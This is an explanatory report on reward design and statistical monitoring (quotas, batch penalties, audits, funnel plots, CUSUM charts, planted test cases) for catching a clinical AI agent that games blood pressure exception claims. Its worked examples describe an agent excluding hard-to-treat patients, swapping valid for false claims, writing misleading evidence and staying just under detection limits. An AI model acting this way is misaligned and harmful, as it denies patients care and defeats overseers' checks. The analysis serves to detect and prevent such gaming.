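In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) worked out when such a limit makes people honest. They credit Townsend with an early version from 1982 that limited how often someone could claim to have had a bad year. In their general scheme, each person makes many similar reports, which have to match the frequencies that the designer expects. If 10% of patients should have exceptions, the doctor has to claim exceptions for exactly 10%. With enough decisions, the doctor's best strategy is to tell the truth about almost every patient.

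Ball and Kattwinkel calculated how large the errors can be with a limited number of patients. If each patient either warrants an exception or does not, and the quota equals the true average rate, the expected share of wrong decisions among K patients is at most:

1 / (2√K)

For 100 patients this is 5%, and for 400 it is 2.5%. These errors come from chance, because a practice that averages 10 valid exceptions per 100 patients will have 7 in some years and 13 in others.

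A quota based on the wrong rate causes errors that don't shrink as the number of patients grows. If 20 of 100 patients warrant an exception and the quota is 10, at least 10 of them go without one. A quota can also become too high. In the earlier example of the April 2026 frailty exclusion, a practice went from 14 exceptions among 100 patients to 4 among 80. A quota left at 14% would allow 11 claims, so 7 could be false.

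Ball and Kattwinkel explain why a payer who tries to avoid this by allowing a range, or by setting the quota from earlier claims, still doesn't create the right incentives. If the payer allows a range, claimants can misreport until they reach whichever end suits them. If early claims determine a later quota, claimants gain by inflating the early ones. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no scheme that links decisions in this way, without using payments, can work fully across even a small range of true rates, unless the claimant had no reason to lie.

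A quota has a more basic problem when the agent is trained only on its score. The theory requires that claimants cannot gain by swapping their reports between cases, but this agent can. At λ = 3, treating the 84-year-old earns 0.2 on average and treating the man who forgets his tablets loses 1.4. If the agent has one claim and claims earn nothing, using it for her leaves a total of −1.4, while using it for him leaves 0.2, so the agent gives the exception to him, the wrong patient.

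### A penalty on the batch-wide rate

Training can use a softer limit, which lowers the reward for every claim when there are too many in a batch. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, used such a penalty for an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions and can decline if it doesn't find enough evidence. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward for declining began at:

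base = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the share of attempts in which an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The researchers call γ the "courage" factor, and a lower value encourages the agent to answer. They then compared the actual share of refusals in the batch, A, with the share they expected, M:

- If A is above M, reward = base − (base + 1) × (A − M) / (1 − M)
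- If A is below M, reward = base + (1 − base) × (M − A) / M

The table shows the reward for declining a question with p = 0.3, at γ = 0.2 and an expected refusal rate of 20%. Trying to answer earns about 0.3 on average, so declining earns more only in the first row.

| Actual refusal rate | Reward for declining |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.21 |
| 40% | −0.09 |
| 60% | −0.39 |

The penalty kept the model from declining almost every question. When the researchers trained the model from scratch with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of questions. With the changing reward, it declined 24.6% and answered 45.9% correctly. The benefit was smaller when the model had first learned from worked examples. It then declined 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly with a fixed reward of 0.2, compared with 22.5% and 50.9% with the changing reward at γ = 0.25. The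 researchers tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues base their expected rate on how hard the questions are, but a scheme for exception claims would have to base it on the number of valid exceptions. Even then, the reward for one patient would depend on which other patients were in the batch. Suppose the expected rate is 10%, and an exception for the 84-year-old normally earns 0.7, compared with 0.6 for giving her the drug. If 30% of the patients in a batch from a care home have valid exceptions and the agent claims all of them, her exception earns 0.7 − 1.7 × 0.2/0.9, or 0.32, and the agent earns more by giving her the drug.

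### How the four compare

| Mechanism | Information needed | Effect on honest claims | Main weakness | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | The number of claims | Every claim costs the same | Ignores whether a claim is valid | Theory only |
| Audit | Evidence on a sample of claims, and the auditor's error rates | Auditors wrongly reject a few | Misuse moves elsewhere, and free text is hard to judge | Theory, simulated hospitals, reports between AI agents |
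| Escalation | A clinician's view of each case | Delay, and some wrong refusals | Takes clinicians' time, and they may defer to the agent | Customer-service agents, small clinical models |
| Quota or batch-wide penalty | The true rate of valid exceptions | Sicker groups of patients lose out | Fails when the mix of patients changes | Theory, and search agents for the penalty |

The clinical evidence on escalation is limited, because Murphy and Saenz's reward used each simulated patient's true risk, which the people running a real scheme would not know. The tests of audits on AI agents come from Ye and Steinhardt's simulated competitions.

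### A combination for the 84-year-old

The mechanisms can make up for one another's weaknesses if the scheme uses each one where the information it requires is available. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) studied managers and governments that want to spend more than they should but know more than their overseers about what is necessary. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets them spend freely up to a limit and request an audit to go beyond it. Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap the audits are. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) describe the same arrangement in world trade rules, where governments can set tariffs freely below a cap but have to justify exceeding it.

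A blood pressure scheme could work in a similar way. The numbers here are invented:

1. The agent can leave a sitting pressure of up to 160 without a claim or a penalty.
2. Above 160, a program looks for the evidence that the exception code requires. If it finds that evidence, the exception earns 0.9. An auditor checks 25% of these claims, with a sensitivity of 0.95, a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid one and a fine of 4.
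3. If the evidence is missing, a clinician decides. An accepted claim earns 0.9 and a refused one loses 0.5.
4. If the total is higher than expected, the auditor checks more claims, but the reward for each valid claim stays the same.
5. The auditor also checks some patients who received the drug.

The free allowance saves effort on small deviations, but the agent can use it to leave a robust patient at 158. The 84-year-old's pressure is 172, so she needs an exception. The table shows the average rewards for her and the other three patients at λ = 1, assuming all four are above 160. The third column assumes the agent has produced misleading evidence, such as its own note of a dizzy spell, for the patients without a valid exception. The fourth assumes clinicians accept 90% of valid claims and 10% of false ones.

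| Patient | Following the guideline | Claim with evidence | Claim decided by a clinician | Best for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 81-year-old | 0.90 | −0.26 | −0.36 | Treat |
| 84-year-old who gets dizzy | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Claim |
| Man who needs several drugs | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.36 | Treat |
| Man who forgets his tablets | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.36 | Treat |

All four decisions are right. If a high total led the auditor to check half of the claims instead of a quarter, the agent would still earn 0.85 for the 84-year-old's exception, so a group of unusually frail patients would not make it more likely to choose the drug.

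The audit only narrowly deters a false claim for the man who forgets his tablets. If its sensitivity fell below about 0.9, the agent would earn more from a false claim than from treating him. A higher fine would fix that but slightly disadvantage honest claimants. Giving the agent a better way to treat him would also help. If a simpler tablet schedule raised his chance of reaching the target from 40% to 60%, the agent would earn 0.2 from treating him instead of losing 0.2, and a false claim would be much less tempting.

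## Can exception rates reveal misuse?

An exception rate can show that a doctor or agent claims more exceptions than expected, but it doesn't show which claims are false, and it often misses small amounts of misuse. If 10% of patients should have exceptions and an agent falsely claims them for another 3%, the agent will usually pass a standard check on 400 decisions. Checking which patients have exceptions is a more sensitive way to detect misuse, and developers can also test an agent in some ways that nobody could test a doctor.

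For decades, health services have used statistical methods to compare rates, mostly to monitor deaths, but none appears to have published results from applying them to exceptions, overrides or escalations by a clinical AI system. Reports on Utah's prescription pilot give an escalation rate, but no expected rate to compare it with. The nearest example, *Closing the gap in implementation of HIV clinical guidelines*, concerns human clinicians. It compared how often health facilities departed from HIV guidelines, for instance by not starting treatment within a month of diagnosis.

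### What rate should a practice have?

A fair comparison accounts for differences between patients. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for deaths after heart surgery. A statistical model predicts each patient's risk of death, and the sum of those risks is the hospital's expected number of deaths. Dividing the actual number by the expected number, then multiplying by the overall death rate, gives the hospital's risk-adjusted rate.

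The same method works for exceptions. Suppose 25% of patients with a history of falls warrant an exception, compared with 5% of other patients, and the overall rate is 10%.

| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a history of falls | 100 | 200 |
| Other patients | 300 | 200 |
| Expected exceptions | 40 | 60 |
| Exceptions claimed | 56 | 56 |
| Unadjusted rate | 14% | 14% |
| Risk-adjusted rate | 14% | 9.3% |

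Practice A claims 40% more exceptions than expected and Practice B slightly fewer, although their unadjusted rates are the same.

The percentages for each group should come from a panel's judgements, because fitting a model to past claims would build past misuse into them. The adjustment also requires clinical details, since patients' age, sex and social position explained very little of the variation between English practices. The national payment system holds no data on individual patients, so nobody can make this adjustment from the published figures. NHS England leaves local health bodies to investigate unusual rates.

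Risk adjustment can also be misused. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) warns that surgeons can exaggerate subjective risk factors, knowingly or not, until they always seem to do better than predicted. In the example above, an agent that wrote "history of falls" into 50 patients' notes would raise its expected number of exceptions by 10. The model should therefore use facts that someone else recorded before the agent made its decision.

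### How large does a difference have to be?

Even an honest practice will have more exceptions than expected in some years, by chance. A funnel plot allows for this by showing each practice's rate against its number of decisions, with limits that narrow as the number grows. If p is the expected rate and n is the number of decisions, the upper limit is usually:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate varies by chance. With an expected rate of 10% and 400 decisions, it is 1.5 percentage points, so the limit is 14.5%. An agent with 40 valid claims and 12 false ones has a rate of 13% and passes.

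The table shows how often an agent with a true rate of 13% would exceed the limit.

| Decisions | Upper limit | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.0% | 3% |
| 400 | 14.5% | 17% |
| 900 | 13.0% | 48% |
| 1,600 | 12.25% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 11.8% | 96% |

Lowering the limit from three standard errors to two detects more misuse but also flags more honest practices. For 400 decisions, the lower limit is 13%, and the chance of detecting this agent rises from 17% to about 47%. But if 6,000 honest practices each made 400 decisions, about 130 would exceed the lower limit by chance, compared with about 10 at three standard errors.

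National clinical audits in England and Wales use both limits. The *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025) from HQIP, which commissions these audits, treats a result more than two standard deviations from the target as an "alert" and a result more than three standard deviations away as an "alarm". After an alarm, the audit team has 10 working days to check its own data. The hospital's lead clinician then has 25 working days to report any errors in the data or explain the result.

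### When honest practices differ by more than chance

The limits above assume that every practice with similar patients has the same underlying rate. In reality, doctors differ in how readily they make exceptions, and no model captures every difference between patients. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, call this extra variation overdispersion. They generally recommend adding it to the variation due to chance:

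limit = p + 3 × √(s² + τ²)

Here s is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the underlying rates among practices. Before τ is estimated, the most extreme results are moved closer to the rest so that they don't inflate it, for example by replacing the top and bottom 10% with the values at those cut-offs.

This allowance makes small amounts of misuse much harder to detect. If τ is 2 percentage points, the limit for 400 decisions rises from 14.5% to 17.5%. More decisions reduce s but not τ, so the limit never falls below 16%, and an agent with a true rate of 13% could stay under it indefinitely. Leaving out the allowance, however, would flag many honest practices. The calculation also cannot distinguish honest variation from misuse. If half the practices claimed false exceptions, their claims would increase τ and raise the limit for every practice.

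The choice of method also affects who gets flagged. Pavlou and colleagues applied three approaches that allow for extra variation to data from 41 heart surgery units. Three units were flagged as outliers, but only one of them was flagged under every approach. Among 88 hospitals that performed a procedure to open blocked heart arteries, two of the seven outliers were flagged under every approach. A payer who fined every practice above a limit would therefore fine some of them only because of the method used.

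### Detecting a gradual increase

A funnel plot usually covers a fixed period, such as a year. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, point out that pooling results over a period can delay detecting a change. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead updates a running total after every decision. E. S. Page developed it for industry in 1954, and Steiner and colleagues adapted it to surgery by adjusting for each patient's risk.

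To detect a rise in the exception rate from 10% to 13%, the chart works as follows:

1. The total starts at 0.
2. Each claim adds ln(0.13/0.10), or 0.26.
3. Each decision without a claim subtracts 0.034, because ln(0.87/0.90) is −0.034.
4. If the total would fall below 0, it returns to 0.
5. If it reaches a set limit, here 4.5, someone investigates.

One claim offsets nearly eight decisions without a claim. At a rate of 10% there are nine such decisions for every claim, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 13% there are fewer than seven, so it tends to rise. By a standard approximation, the chart would take about 800 decisions to detect the agent and would give a false alarm about once in 23,000 honest decisions. A practice that made 400 decisions a year would need two years, but an agent that made 1,000 a week would need less than a week. Its developer could accept slower detection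 and set a higher limit to reduce false alarms.

The risk-adjusted version gives more weight to claims for patients who are less likely to have a valid exception. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a claim, each claim adds ln(2/(1 + p)), where p is the patient's probability of a valid exception. A claim for the robust 81-year-old, whose probability is perhaps 2%, adds 0.67. A claim for the 84-year-old who gets dizzy, whose probability is 70%, adds 0.16.

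*Standard Operating Procedure for Transplanting Centre Following a Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Signal* (2025) describes how NHSBT, which oversees organ transplants in the UK, uses these charts. NHSBT updates them monthly for liver, heart and lung transplants and quarterly for kidney and pancreas transplants, and publishes risk-adjusted funnel plots every year. When a chart reaches its limit, the transplant centre has to explain each death or failed transplant since the total was last at its baseline. An auditor of exceptions could likewise start with the claims that had pushed up the total. For the agent at 13%, about a quarter of those claims would be false.

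A CUSUM detects only changes from a baseline exception rate. If that baseline comes from the agent's own past decisions, the CUSUM won't flag an agent that has always claimed too many exceptions. If the developer keeps updating the baseline from recent decisions, a slow increase may never trigger the alarm.

### Which patients have the exceptions?

Two agents with the same exception rate can make very different claims. In this invented example, each agent sees the same 1,000 patients and claims 100 exceptions.

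| Patients | Number | Claims by honest agent | Claims by strategic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for an exception, likely to reach target | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Evidence for an exception, unlikely to reach target | 40 | 36 | 35 |
| No such evidence, likely to reach target | 700 | 7 | 0 |
| No such evidence, unlikely to reach target | 200 | 2 | 60 |

Both agents have an overall exception rate of 10%, so neither a funnel plot nor a CUSUM of that rate would distinguish them. But among patients with no evidence for an exception, the strategic agent claims one for 30% of those who are unlikely to reach the target and for none of the others. Comparing these two groups is close to a direct test for strategic exclusion, though it isn't proof, because patients who are difficult to treat may also have more valid reasons that nobody recorded. An auditor should start with those 60 claims.

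Misuse may also show up around payment thresholds. Economists look for bunching, an unusual number of people or firms at a point where the incentive changes. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews these methods, which began in tax research. In the English blood pressure scheme, a practice earns nothing from another exception once its score reaches 85%. If practices claim exceptions to reach full payment, claims should be most common where the score would otherwise have fallen just short, and final scores should cluster at 85% or slightly above. Claims may also surge near the end of the payment year. Both patterns are evidence that payment influenced the claims, but honest late searches for valid exceptions would produce them too.

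Blood pressure readings show similar patterns. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* examined readings from 11 clinics run by HealthPartners, a US health system. After the clinics switched to automated monitors, readings of 138, just below the common target of 140, still appeared more often than expected, particularly as the last reading of a visit. Staff may have repeated the measurement until it fell below 140. Some repeats are good practice, because a first reading can be too high.

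A scheme that accepted an exception for a blood pressure drop of 20 mmHg on standing should also check for too many drops of 20 to 22 mmHg and too few of 17 to 19, which would suggest that someone was choosing or altering readings. This check works only for a large group of patients, because a single reading at the threshold can be valid, as the 84-year-old's drop of exactly 20 is.

Patients' outcomes after an exception can also help test the stated reason. If an agent claims that patients get dizzy on standing, later readings at another clinic should often show their blood pressure dropping when they stand. Some honest claims will fail this check because blood pressure varies, so the agent's patients should be compared with patients whose exceptions a panel has confirmed. Deaths are a poorer test because doctors rightly make more exceptions for people near the end of life.

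### Tests that only work on software

Researchers cannot observe what a doctor would decide for the same patient both with and without a payment at stake, so they have to compare different periods or practices. *Impact of ‘Stretch’ Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* (Pape, Huckvale and colleagues, 2015) has this limitation. It found that extra payments for higher targets raised exception rates in one local English scheme.

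With an agent, a tester can switch the target off. Suppose the tester runs 400 patient records twice, once with instructions that describe the target and its effect on the score, and once without them. The results are:

| Agent's decision | Records |
|---|---|
| Exception both times | 38 |
| Exception only with the target | 14 |
| Exception only without the target | 2 |
| No exception either time | 346 |

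The exception rate is 13% with the target and 10% without it. A funnel plot would miss this difference. Comparing the same patients with and without the target is more sensitive because it removes differences in case mix. If the target had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

This test would miss an agent that training has taught to claim exceptions for difficult patients whether or not its instructions mention a target. To detect that habit, a developer would have to compare the agent with a version from before the training, or with one trained on the same cases without a reward for exceptions.

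Planted cases can reveal such a habit directly. A panel decides which patients warrant an exception, and the tester then mixes those cases with ordinary ones. The strategic agent in the earlier table claimed exceptions for 30% of difficult patients who had no evidence for one. Given ten such planted patients, it would have a 97% chance of making at least one false claim. One false claim could be an honest mistake, so a real test would need more cases. It would also need patients with valid exceptions, because otherwise an agent that never claimed one would pass.

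Developers can run the same planted cases on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If exception claims become more common for the man who forgets his tablets but not for the 84-year-old, the agent is probably learning to avoid difficult patients. If they increase only for patients like her, it may be learning good judgement. The overall exception rate could rise by the same amount either way. Developers should keep these cases out of training, or the agent could learn the answers without changing how it treats other patients.

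### When a high rate is honest

A practice with many frail patients may exceed the limit even after risk adjustment. Health services that monitor deaths face the same problem, and they treat a high rate as a reason to investigate. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) found more deaths than expected at 11 of 118 hospital trusts in the year to March 2026. It calls this result a "smoke alarm" and warns against treating it as a judgement on the quality of care. NHSBT also says that a signal may reflect sicker patients, chance or worse care.

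A normal rate doesn't prove that claims are honest. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* found signs of systematic differences in mortality among Dutch intensive care units that were all within the control limits.

The best response to both problems is to use rates to choose some audits and to choose the rest at random. England's former health regulator did this with hospital inspections. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, in 2006 its inspectors found undeclared failures in 26% of checks at trusts flagged as high risk and in 13% of checks at trusts chosen at random. The data helped inspectors find failures, but they would have missed many others if they had inspected only the flagged trusts.

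### When every peer is the same model

Funnel plots often use the average of all practices as the expected rate. If 50 hospitals use copies of one agent, and each copy adds false claims for 3% of patients, the average rises from 10% to 13% and none of the hospitals stands out. Their similar rates are not independent evidence that 13% is right, because the same agent contributed to all of them.

The expected rate therefore has to come from outside the group, for example from panel judgements of similar patients. HQIP's older guidance, *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), already allows targets based on external data or clinical judgement. With an outside standard, having many copies becomes an advantage. If each of the 50 hospitals contributes 400 decisions, the pooled standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance could not explain a 3-point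 excess. The accuracy of the standard then matters more than the number of decisions, because if the panel's rate could be wrong by 3 points, no number of decisions would show whether the excess was real.

### When the agent learns the limit

If training penalizes an agent only when its exception rate is above a limit, the agent can learn to stay just below it. Over 400 decisions, an agent with 40 valid claims could add 18 false ones for a rate of exactly 14.5%. A penalty on the batch-wide rate has the same weakness if the penalty allows more claims than patients need. As under a quota, the agent could also replace valid claims with false ones without changing its total.

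A CUSUM reduces this allowance, because an agent that stays at 13% will eventually trigger it. But the chart in the example would rarely detect an agent that added only 1 percentage point, because the chart's total would tend to fall back to zero. Monitoring the rate can therefore limit false claims but not eliminate them.

Developers can protect the more sensitive tests by keeping them out of the reward. If they find misuse, they should correct the reward that caused it, not just penalize the agent for failing the test. But a developer who retrains the agent until it passes is still indirectly selecting for agents that pass, so a separate organization should hold a final set of planted cases and replace them after each use.
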